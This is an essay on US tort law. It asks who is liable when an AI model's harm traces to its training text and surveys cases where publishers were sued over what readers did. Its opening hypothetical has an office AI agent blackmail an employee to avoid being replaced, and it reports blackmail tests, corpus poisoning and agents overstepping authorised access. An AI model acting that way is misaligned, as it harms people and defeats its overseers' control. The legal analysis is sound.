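# Who is responsible when an AI model's harmful conduct traces to published text

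## How published text reaches a model and how tort law assigns responsibility

AI language models learn to write, and increasingly to act, from text that people wrote, such as news reports, forum posts, computer code and novels. This text is called a model's training corpus, and the organisation that chooses the data, trains the model and releases it is the developer. When a model does harm, some developers now trace its conduct to the corpus. This raises the question of how tort law, under which an injured person claims compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, should divide responsibility among the developer, the people who assembled the data and the people who wrote the original texts. Courts, most of them American, have long dealt with a related problem called content-inspired harm, in which someone causes an injury after reading a book, watching a film or playing a game,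 and the victim's side blames the work.

In a hypothetical case, a freight company gives an AI agent, a model that can operate software and carry out tasks by itself, full access to its office email. An employee arranges to replace the agent with a rival product. The agent has found evidence in the email that the employee is having an affair, and it writes to the employee, threatening to tell the family unless the replacement stops. The employee breaks down, misses months of work and loses pay. The developer investigates and announces that the agent learned this behavior from stories about hostile AI. One of those stories, published in an online magazine in 2011, is about a ship's computer that blackmails its captain to keep the crew from switching it off.

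Developers have reported such conduct in tests. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) described models that resorted to blackmail in made-up scenarios. The company, which makes the Claude models, knew of no such case in real use at the time. It later blamed the behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted by Leistner (2026) in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Real incidents have since come closer to the test scenarios. In *Malicious AI*, the security writer Schneier (2026) relayed an account of an agent that had apparently published an attack on a software maintainer, though a reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions.

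### The route from author to harm

The ship story's author decides what to write and whether to publish it. The magazine decides whether to put it on the open web and whether to ask crawlers to stay away. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds, and its operator chooses where it goes. If the author takes the page down after a crawler has saved it, the saved copy is unaffected. Some texts get into datasets in other ways. Independent developers compiled a dataset of books called Books3, and Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta* summarises a suit in which authors accuse Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg of training models on it without permission.

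The next party is the data curator, who collects, filters or distributes a dataset for training and is sometimes the developer itself. Raw crawls are full of spam and duplicates, so the curator discards a lot of text and could, in principle, discard the ship story too. This is the last stage at which the story can be removed by deleting a file.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the corpus. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that a model is a vast array of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds in the opening words of a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this process across the corpus. The ship story contributes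 only a tiny part of these adjustments, and deleting it from the dataset afterwards does not change the weights. A developer that wanted a model free of the story would have to train one without it, or try to offset its influence through further training. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright and training data, argues that later adjusting a model's outputs generally cannot cure unlawful copying at the training stage.

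A model learns to predict words, and to continue the ship story convincingly it has to work out what the computer would say next. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate the characters in text, including science-fiction robots, and that later training refines one such character, the helpful assistant, without fundamentally changing its nature. Anthropic is unsure how much of a model's behaviour this theory explains and whether it will hold as later training grows longer, but it gives the developer in the example a coherent account of where the threat came from.

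In post-training, a developer trains a pretrained model to act as an assistant and behave as intended. People, or increasingly other models, write examples of good responses for the model to learn from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on human judgments and use its scores to train the first model to give better-rated answers. More recently, they have added a lot of trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. The developer decides which conduct to reward and which situations to cover, and can also counteract the ship story at this stage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) largely attributes Claude's blackmail in tests to gaps in safety training, and reports that training on new stories about well-behaved AI reduced it.

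The developer then chooses how to release the model. If customers can use it only through the developer's own interface, the developer can monitor, restrict or cut off their use. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, because anyone can keep a copy. The freight company decides which mailboxes the agent may read, what standing instructions it follows and whether a person approves its outgoing messages. Requiring that approval could have stopped the threat whatever the agent had learned from fiction. Most of the power to prevent this harm lies late in the chain. The author had control only at the beginning, in 2011, and could not have known which models would learn from the story or what people would use them for.

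### What the employee would have to prove

In the United States tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. Its most general claim is negligence, which Ramakrishnan identifies as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The employee suing the developer would have to establish duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. (A claim against the freight company, as the employer, would normally go through workers' compensation instead.)

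A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. An article in Lawfare describes the general duty as one that a company or person owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. A developer that sells office agents and has read the published blackmail tests would struggle to argue that it could not foresee harm to office workers. The ship story's author, however, was writing for a magazine's readers, and in cases about books and games, courts have mostly declined to hold authors liable for what a reader does to a stranger.

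Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The employee would want to know whether the developer tested the agent for this behaviour before release, and what it did with the results. The developer holds much of that evidence, and getting it costs money. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer carelessness from the conduct alone when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Breach is also hard to show against the author, because it is hard to say what a reasonably careful version of the ship story would have looked like.

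Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The developer's conduct probably meets this test, since there would probably have been no threat if the developer had trained the agent properly or held it back. The ship story most likely fails it, because the corpus contains a great many stories about hostile machines and an agent trained without this one would have behaved much the same. The same is true of each of the other stories, so a strict application of the test leads to the odd result that no story caused the blackmail, even if all of them together did. Courts have special rules for harms with several sufficient causes. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house when either would have been enough. Those rules are hard to extend to a training corpus, because one short story would not have been enough to cause the blackmail.

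Proximate cause limits which consequences of a factual cause a person is liable for. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) says the test is whether the connection between breach and injury is direct enough as a matter of public policy, and that a defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably anticipate. Foreseeability therefore matters a second time, and the agent's threat is close to what the developer should have worried about and far from anything the author did. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, doubts that the test is much use for them. If neither developer nor user can predict the particular path by which an agent does harm, it argues, proximate cause becomes "a legal fiction applied retroactively". That objection is weaker in the blackmail example, because courts generally ask about the kind of harm rather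 than its exact mechanism, and developers had published tests showing this kind.

The employee's claim may fail on damage. The general duty of care protects people's bodies and property, but the employee has suffered distress and lost pay. Ramakrishnan shows that ordinary negligence doctrine offers such a victim little. People can sue over carelessly inflicted emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, as when someone witnesses the negligent killing of a close relative. Recovering pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury to the person or property, usually requires a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts squawking about the markets. A stranger who loses money trading on the parrot's tips has no claim against the trader, and existing doctrine does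 not distinguish that trader from a careless developer whose model defrauds people.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, such as blackmail. Without a duty of this kind, the employee could lose however careless the developer was, and the court would never consider the stories. Suing for an intentional tort looks no easier. The Congressional Research Service explains that intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct by someone who meant to cause severe anguish. The developer did not mean to cause any, and the employee cannot sue the agent because it is not a legal person.

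A defendant can also point to a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier actor of liability. Ordinarily, the earlier actor must have been unable to foresee the later act. The author could most obviously point to the developer's decision to train on the story and release the resulting model. The developer might point to the agent's decision to send the threat, but it is not clear that an agent counts as "someone else" under this rule. A California statute cited by Ramakrishnan bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

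Under strict product liability, the employee would not have to prove carelessness in the ordinary sense. A commercial seller is liable for injuries from a defective product, partly on the ground that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than an individual can. The plaintiff must still show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect was both the factual and the proximate cause of the injury. The employee would argue that a disposition to blackmail people is a defect in an office agent, which seems right if the agent is a product. But according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product or a service.

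Legal liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, a seller may have to pay for an injury that nobody could fairly blame it for. The ship story's author might feel uneasy about the employee's ordeal, perhaps with some reason, and still owe nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats it as an open question how far causation in law differs from causation in science and everyday life. When the developer announces that the agent learned blackmail from fiction, it is making a scientific claim about training. That claim could be correct and still leave open whether the author or the developer did anything wrong.

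### A machine in the reader's place

In the older cases, a person read the work and chose to act, and courts could treat that person as the main wrongdoer even if he or she could not pay damages. Here a company copied the work into a machine, and the machine acted. Quite possibly nobody at the developer read the ship story, let alone decided to imitate it. Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier's post, wrote that AI can no more assume responsibility than a typewriter can, and that the human agent should bear any blame. That is hard to apply to the example, because no human decided to blackmail anyone. The share of responsibility that used to rest on the reader has to go to the companies that built and deployed the agent, to the people who supplied the words, or to no one.

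The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate, partly because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and partly because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. That list does not include authors or data curators.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an author is liable for what a model did after training on the author's text, and no suit over that question has come to light. Writers have appeared in AI litigation as plaintiffs. Insurance Journal's *New York Times Reporter Sues Google, xAI, OpenAI Over Chatbot Training* (2025) covers one of several copyright cases, filed against six AI companies. In the Books3 suit, the authors also named the EleutherAI Institute, a research organisation, as a defendant, but over copying rather than anything a model did.

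Lawsuits over what models do have targeted AI companies. Ramakrishnan lists more than a dozen, many of them over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or fed delusions, and Character.AI and Google had agreed by January 2026 to settle five such cases. In November 2026 four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege, among other things, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The choice of defendants does not necessarily reflect a view about who is most at fault. Injured people tend to sue whoever has the most money, as *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* observes, and a short-story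 writer is rarely the richest potential defendant.

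## The view that authors and publishers are not answerable

Injured people and bereaved families have also sued publishers, film studios, broadcasters and game companies over what a reader, viewer or player did, and American courts have rejected almost all of these suits. In those courts' view, with a few narrow exceptions, someone who publishes words or images does not owe damages when a member of the audience hurts somebody. Courts have given several independent reasons for this, and a plaintiff has to overcome every one. Nearly all the defendants were companies, but most of the reasoning would protect individual writers too.

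### The Paducah school shooting

On December 1, 1997, Michael Carneal, a 14-year-old student, carried a pistol and five shotguns into the lobby of Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky, and fired into a crowd. He killed Jessica James, Kayce Steger and Nicole Hadley and wounded five others. Investigators learned that he regularly played shooting games such as *Doom* and *Quake* and visited pornographic websites. He also owned a tape of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film with a dream scene, a few minutes long, in which a student kills a teacher and several classmates.

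The girls' parents sued the companies behind the games, the film and the websites. They alleged that the games had made violence pleasurable and had taught Carneal to shoot without teaching any restraint. They also cited a psychiatrist who thought the material had profoundly influenced him. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed the suit before trial in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2000). The parents appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky.

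The parents' appeal led to the fullest statement of the view, the Sixth Circuit's decision in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002). The parents lost even though the judges had to assume at that stage that everything in the complaint was true, including the claim that Carneal would not have killed anyone without the games and films he regularly played and watched. The judges never examined whether violent media are harmful, so the decision is not evidence that such media are harmless.

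Under Kentucky law everyone must take ordinary care to prevent foreseeable injury to others, so the companies owed the girls a duty only if they could reasonably have foreseen the deaths. Judge Boggs, writing for the court, found Carneal's reaction "simply too idiosyncratic" to anticipate. Of the millions of people who play shooting games, at most a handful have later shot people in a classroom.

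Boggs conceded that this looked at first like "little more than an assertion". Mental health experts could plausibly explain how an unstable, impressionable teenager might react to *Doom*, and it was not far-fetched to predict that someone like Carneal existed. Boggs also could not find any standard for how unlikely a harm must be before it counts as unforeseeable. Kentucky's courts had held that a bar serving a drunk customer should foresee a car crash but not a shooting. That distinction is sensible, but it gives no threshold that could be applied to a video game. Boggs noted that those courts had admitted that deciding whether a duty exists is "essentially a policy determination". This matters because a policy judgment about game companies and film studios need not hold for a different kind of defendant.

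Under one relevant policy, people may ordinarily assume that others will not commit intentional crimes, partly because the threat of punishment deters most people. Another reason is that criminal law concentrates responsibility on the person who commits the crime and any accomplices. Boggs reasoned that making a game company pay as well would imply that the killer was not entirely responsible for the killing.

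The argument about odds is the better of the two. Tort law often makes a second party pay without excusing the first. In an example Boggs discussed, a Kentucky landlord had piled trash against a tenant's store, and an arsonist set fire to it. The state's highest court held that the arson did not cut off the landlord's liability. The ruling does not imply that the arsonist was only partly to blame.

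The rule about other people's crimes has exceptions for a defendant who has a special relationship with the victim, as the state does with someone in its custody, or who supplied the means of the crime. Courts had imposed liability for letting a young child get hold of blasting caps or a gun, and for equipping an older person whose violent plans were already clear. The parents could argue that the companies had given Carneal the psychological tools for murder. Boggs answered that the companies did not know Carneal existed, whereas in every case the court had found, the defendant knew of a particular person's dangerous tendencies. No court had treated ideas and images as the tools of a crime. An idea, unlike a gun, is at least one step removed from whatever causes the injury.

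The judges also worried about the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, which limits awards of damages as well as criminal penalties. They did not decide the constitutional question, but they counted it as another reason not to recognise a duty. They reasoned that a legislature that wants to keep violent games away from children has to write a rule, which a court can then check to see whether it is narrow enough. A jury in a negligence case only returns a verdict, so nobody would know which omission it had punished. The jury would weigh the burden of keeping the games from Carneal against three deaths, without considering the value of the speech.

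Even if the defendants had owed a duty, the parents would probably have lost on causation. The judges thought that Carneal's decision to kill would likely count as a superseding cause, as the trial judge had held, but they did not need to decide the point. The strict product liability claim failed because the parents' complaint was about words and images. Boggs wrote that if a video cassette had exploded and hurt its user, its maker would have been liable.

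### Dungeons & Dragons and Columbine

Boggs relied heavily on *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), which the Sixth Circuit had decided twelve years earlier. Johnny Burnett, a devoted player of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, had shot himself, and his mother, Sheila Watters, claimed that the game had come to dominate his mind. The judges ruled for the game's maker, reasoning that it could not examine the mental state of every buyer and that the only practical way to keep the game from fragile players was not to sell it. They also saw no reason to suppose that the company had foreseen the suicide when the boy's own mother had not.

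They added that nobody could know whether Burnett would have lived if he had never played. The Paducah parents never faced this doubt about factual cause because the court assumed causation in their favour. Boggs later acknowledged that *Watters* may have confused foreseeability with carelessness. A company is not careless for failing to do something impossibly expensive, such as screening a million customers, but it may still be able to foresee that one of them will come to harm.

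William Sanders, a teacher, died in the 1999 attack on Columbine High School. His widow and stepchildren sued many of the same companies on nearly identical allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado ruled against them in *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment, Inc.* (2002), a few months before the Paducah appeal ended. Colorado judges weigh four things to decide whether a duty exists: how foreseeable the harm was, how socially useful the defendant's conduct is, how burdensome guarding against the harm would be, and what would follow from imposing that burden. Judge Babcock found that all four weighed heavily against the family.

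The family had pointed to research linking violent media to violence in children. Babcock replied that this research might have led the companies to speculate that some disturbed person would react badly, but that speculation does not create a duty. He also held outright that the killers' acts were a superseding cause. His decision mainly adds an explicit assessment of the speech's value. He wrote that violence runs through classic literature as well as video games, and that works of imagination are useful to society even when they are violent. Under Colorado's test, a judge can weigh that usefulness before any jury hears the case, which partly addresses Boggs's worry.

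### Incitement and slow influence

The First Amendment does not protect incitement, which the Supreme Court defined in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had warned in a speech that there might have to be some revenge if the government kept suppressing white people, as judges recounted in the Fifth Circuit's *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc* (1987). Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state may punish a call to break the law only if the speaker directs it to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to succeed. Four years later, the Court applied this test to a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. It held that he was, at worst, urging people to break the law at some indefinite time, which was not enough to punish him.

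Slow influence on a person's character fails every part of the *Brandenburg* test. The Paducah parents argued that long exposure to violent entertainment had worn away Carneal's moral discomfort with violence. The Sixth Circuit called this a "glacial process of personality development", which is far from imminent action. The companies had not intended anyone to shoot, and calling violence a likely result of playing *Doom* is a much stronger claim than calling it foreseeable. The parents proposed a looser test for entertainment, arguing that *Brandenburg* was about political advocacy, but federal courts have generally refused to make that distinction. Oddly, this means that the more deeply and gradually a work shapes someone, the harder it is for a victim to show that its author incited anything.

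Incitement matters most where the harm was easier to foresee. NBC broadcast *Born Innocent* at 8 p.m. one evening in September 1974. In the film, girls in a state-run home sexually assault another girl with an object. Four days later, minors who had watched and discussed the scene attacked a nine-year-old girl in a similar way on a San Francisco beach. Her lawyer offered to show that NBC knew of studies on child violence and should have expected imitation, but told the jury that there would be no attempt to prove incitement.

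That concession ended the case in the California Court of Appeal's *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co* (1981). The judges held that liability for mere negligence would lead networks to censor themselves, and could leave adults with only what is fit for children to watch. They also could not see how to confine such liability to fiction, since a child can just as easily imitate something in a news programme or a documentary. They relied on free speech where the court in *James* relied on unforeseeability, and did not hold that the attack was unforeseeable.

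In *Herceg*, a jury had found for the victims. *Hustler* printed an article in 1981 about autoerotic asphyxia, a sexual practice that often kills, and warned readers at least ten times of the danger. A 14-year-old, whom the court called Troy D., read the article, attempted the practice and died. A close friend found his body the next morning, with the magazine open near it. The jury awarded his mother and the friend $182,000 in total.

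The Fifth Circuit reversed the award. It accepted the jury's view that Troy had read the article immediately beforehand and was not mentally ill, so the causal link was about as strong as it is likely to be in any such case. But the court found that an article full of warnings could not fairly be read as advocacy, let alone incitement. The judges wrote that free speech rests on confidence that its benefits outweigh the harm it does, not on a "naive belief that speech can do no harm".

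They also doubted that the idea of incitement applies to print at all, because it grew out of concern about crowds. They quoted John Stuart Mill, who thought people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but may deserve punishment for shouting it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. They did not decide whether written material could ever qualify as incitement.

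### The radio station that lost

One broadcaster did have to pay damages. In July 1970 KHJ, a Los Angeles rock station with a large teenage audience, had a disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele drive around the area in a conspicuous red car. The station announced each destination and gave cash, $25 in one case, to the first listener who found him and met some condition, such as answering a question. Two teenagers in separate cars, one of them aged 17, reached one stop too late and chased Steele towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the centre divider, killing the driver. The 17-year-old stopped briefly to tell a police officer, then drove on, found Steele and collected a prize.

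A jury awarded the dead man's wife and children $300,000 against the station and the other teenager, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). KHJ pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the contest before, but the judges replied that this argument would deny compensation to the first victim of any danger. Steele had noticed cars following him from stop to stop, and one announcer had advised parents to get their children off the street. The listeners' careless driving did not excuse the station, because its broadcast had created that hazard. The judges also wrote that the First Amendment does not permit the infliction of physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

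Read literally, that sentence would remove much of the protection publishers have, and later courts have largely limited it to the facts of its case. The California Court of Appeal distinguished KHJ, which had repeatedly urged its listeners to race, from NBC, which had not encouraged anyone to imitate its film. The Fifth Circuit complained that *Weirum* gave no guidance on how to tell protected speech from dangerous speech, and suggested that a promotional stunt might deserve less protection anyway.

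The timing seems at least as important. KHJ was directing particular people while they drove, could learn from Steele what was happening, and could have chosen a safer contest without giving up anything it wanted to say. A novelist or film director has no comparable control over an audience.

### The mushroom guide

In most of these cases the reader or viewer did something the publisher had never asked for. In the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), however, the two plaintiffs used a book for its intended purpose. They bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to help them collect and eat wild mushrooms, relied on its descriptions in 1988, and became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They claimed that the book gave misleading information about the deadliest species. Most of what protected the game companies in *James* was irrelevant because the case involved no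 criminal or unusual reader, but Putnam, the American publisher, still won.

On strict product liability, the judges used a book of Shakespeare's sonnets as an example. They said its paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. They saw some appeal in spreading the cost of injuries, as strict liability does for manufactured goods, but feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every injury that followed. They therefore accepted the risk that words and ideas would spread beyond the courts' control.

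The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to books that teach an inherently dangerous activity. The judges did not believe this limit could be maintained, and they refused to treat a book on how to exercise properly differently from one on how to live a good life. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges distinguished the charts from books because they were technical tools, more like a compass.

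The negligence claim depended on whether Putnam had to check the book's accuracy. The judges found that being a publisher does not by itself create that duty. Other courts had likewise found publishers not liable to a nursing student who tried a remedy from a textbook, and to people injured in an explosion while following a book on metalsmithing. A publisher can take on the duty voluntarily, however. A California court had held *Good Housekeeping* liable for a defective product that the magazine had examined and given its seal. Putnam did not have to print a warning either, because it would have had to check the whole text to know what to warn about.

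*Winter* leaves authors' liability unclear. Putnam had bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. The two British authors were not defendants. The judges listed negligence and misrepresentation among the kinds of law that can apply to ideas and expression, and remarked that a claim of intentional misrepresentation might be stronger. According to a summary on the legal website Justia, the court held that misrepresentations may make an author liable, but the court did not decide that.

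In 1997, a Colorado appeals court held that an author generally owes readers no duty of care, in a case where a patient was injured after taking a dentist's controversial advice. Judge Babcock later followed that ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Still, the argument that checking is too burdensome seems much weaker coming from the person who wrote the descriptions than from a company that imported the book. The view has its weakest support when the text is factual instruction rather than fiction.

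### The Buffalo shooting

The most recent major case involved companies that mostly carried other people's words. In May 2022 Payton Gendron, who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Alphabet, Reddit, Amazon and other companies. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused the firms of building platforms that promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use, and of helping to radicalise Gendron. Suing over the platforms' design might have let them avoid the precedents about books and films.

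A trial judge allowed the suits to go ahead, but an intermediate court, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The internet law scholar Goldman reported in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the judges split 3–2 and that the majority relied on both the First Amendment and Section 230. Section 230 is a federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In a passage quoted by the New York Appellate Digest (2025), the majority held that a service keeps this protection when it uses an algorithm to recommend posts.

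On November 23, 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, voted four to three to uphold the dismissal, but on a different main ground. In a short unsigned opinion, the majority cleared Meta, Alphabet and Reddit for lack of proximate cause (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). They called the shooter's conduct "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", which left nothing for a jury to decide. They relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the plaintiffs had never specified what was addictive about those services.

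Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote settled the result, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design. She had little doubt that a young user whose own mental health suffered could plead a sufficient connection. These plaintiffs, however, were the victims of a user who had researched and planned the murders at length. Halligan knew of no other case where a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. She also noted that the plaintiffs could not tell their story without the racist posts, despite their emphasis on design. The majority limited its conclusion to the unusual facts in a footnote.

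The three dissenters thought the families had alleged enough to continue. Peltz reports that they pointed to Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict". Goldman doubts that the court meant so brief an opinion to carry much weight as precedent. The outcome matches that of *James*, but one more vote for the dissenters would have reversed it. Courts seem less sure when a plaintiff attacks how a company delivers content rather than the content itself.

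### Victims who go unpaid

The main objection to these cases is that they leave people with terrible injuries and nobody to compensate them. Carneal was a teenager facing 25 years in prison and could hardly have compensated three families. Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit put the objection most forcefully, in a separate opinion in *Herceg*. She agreed that the verdict could not stand, because the plaintiffs had tried the case on the wrong theory, but she objected to the breadth of the majority's reasoning. She wrote that no federal court had held that "death is a legitimate price to pay for freedom of speech".

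Jones argued that *Hustler* sold sexual arousal rather than ideas and deserved only limited protection. The Supreme Court had already let a business recover damages for a careless and false credit report, and she thought a child's life must count for at least as much as a company's reputation. She added that publishers could insure against such claims, as manufacturers do, and she did not expect many claims, since the article had led to only one lawsuit.

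The majority answered that if a plaintiff could win by persuading a jury that an idea was bad and had helped cause an injury, articles about hang-gliding or the dangers of crack cocaine would also be at risk. This argument draws on a remark in the Supreme Court's libel decision *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that fear of damages may inhibit speakers more than fear of prosecution. The California Court of Appeal also quoted that remark. The judges offered these as predictions and cited no measurements of how much publishers would hold back. But Jones's single lawsuit is weak evidence against the predictions, because few people sue when the law gives them little hope of winning.

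The reply is strongest for fiction and general entertainment. A driver can avoid most accidents by slowing down, but a writer cannot guard against a one-in-a-million reader by writing more carefully. The only safe course is to avoid the subject, which deprives the public of the work. The reply is weaker for something like the mushroom guide, where more care would have produced a better book.

Some victims may be able to recover damages from someone else. Insurance Journal reported that in 2025 the Fourth Department dismissed the Buffalo families' claims against the social media companies and, in the same week, allowed a suit over the shooting to proceed against a gun maker, MEAN LLC.

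## The view that some authors are answerable for instructions and planted text

On a competing view, an author who wants people to get hurt, and whose words help someone hurt them, should pay damages like any other accomplice. In most of the cases that publishers won, nobody could show that the publisher had wanted anyone to get hurt. The view rests on one strong American precedent, about a murder manual, and several weaker ones. It would not apply to whoever wrote the ship story, but it could apply to some other people whose text ends up in a training corpus, above all anyone who puts text there so that models will misbehave.

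### The murder manual

On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her quadriplegic eight-year-old son, Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Perry did not know any of them. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him, hoping to receive about $2 million held in trust for Trevor.

A little over a year earlier, Perry had ordered two books from Paladin, a mail-order publisher in Boulder, Colorado. One was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, which contains 130 pages of instructions on finding clients, killing people for money and avoiding arrest. Westword's *Death Sentences* describes it as purportedly the work of a professional killer. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. On their appeal, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, matched more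 than a dozen of Perry's steps to passages in the book (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, 1997).

The two sides had agreed on a set of facts, for that stage of the case only, so that the courts could decide whether the First Amendment barred the suit outright. Paladin accepted that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it had known and intended that they would use it to plan and carry out contract killings, and that it had assisted Perry in these murders. The relatives conceded that Paladin had also hoped to sell to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasised about killing. Both sides agreed that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plan.

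The trial judge still ruled for Paladin, finding that the book taught murder but did not incite it. The judge also accepted Paladin's later explanation that by "intended" criminal use it meant only that it knew some buyers would be criminals. The Fourth Circuit rejected both points. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that Paladin could not change an agreed statement on its own, and that the incitement test in *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for lawbreaking, not people who teach others how to do it.

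Aiding and abetting means helping or encouraging someone else to commit a wrong, and in Maryland a person can do it with words alone. Luttig treated the instructions as conduct carried out through words, like extortion or conspiracy. Courts had upheld convictions of speakers who taught audiences to file false tax returns. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit had denied a First Amendment defence to a man who sold drug-making instructions by mail to customers he did not otherwise know. Aiding and abetting does not require the crime to be imminent, which would be hard to show here because Perry killed a little over thirteen months after ordering the book.

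The rule could easily have become too broad. Luttig quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who thought that civil liability for aiding a crime required only that the crime be the natural consequence of what the helper did. For books, this is close to the foreseeability test that had worried judges in the earlier cases. Luttig therefore accepted that the First Amendment may require more for liability, so that a publisher with a wide audience might not be liable merely for foreseeing, or even knowing, that someone could misuse the information, but he did not extend this protection to a publisher that acts with the purpose of assisting crime.

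The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could find that purpose even without Paladin's concessions. The book was a self-described instruction manual for murder, and it glamorised killing at length. Paladin's advertising seemed designed to appeal to criminals, and the book had no believable lawful use. Buyers also had to send for a catalogue and then order by post, so a jury could treat them as a small, self-selected group already inclined towards murder. This last inference seems strained, because the book sold about 13,000 copies and presumably almost none of its buyers killed anyone.

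Media companies warned that no film, song or news report would be safe. Luttig answered that film-makers and broadcasters almost never intend anyone to copy a crime they depict, and that news reporting could never support this kind of liability. He also thought that plaintiffs suing over manuals for lawful activities, or for activities that are only sometimes unlawful, would rarely be able to prove intent.

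The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1998). The trial was due to begin in May 1999, a month after the Columbine shooting, and the judge refused Paladin's request to delay it. Just before it started, Paladin agreed to pay several million dollars and withdraw the book, so no jury decided whether Paladin had really wanted what it conceded. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) put the rumoured sum at about $5 million and quoted Paladin's complaint that its insurer had made the decision to settle.

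Rodney Smolla, a law professor who represented the relatives, told the Los Angeles Times that the case had drawn a new line, under which people who distribute information with the intent to assist criminals can be held accountable (*Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*). Martin Garbus, an expert on publishing law, called the settlement "awful" in Publishers Weekly and said that many other books contained the same information, including Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. That could matter to causation, because Perry might have learned his methods elsewhere, but it has little bearing on blame, because someone who helps a criminal is not excused by the fact that the criminal could have found help elsewhere.

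Critics had better grounds to worry about how widely other courts would apply the ruling. In 1998 a Louisiana appeals court cited it in refusing to block a suit against Oliver Stone, whose film *Natural Born Killers* had allegedly inspired a couple's shootings. Luttig had said such cases were different. The suit eventually failed, but only after years of litigation.

### Liability without a confession

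In September 1998 Robert Jones, who had also ordered *Hit Man*, tried to murder Bobby Joe Wilson in her bed and assaulted her young son lying beside her. Wilson's husband had approached Jones about killing her for a life insurance payout. She survived and sued Paladin for $4.7 million, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *'Hit Man' publisher sued again by a victim of manual user* (2000).

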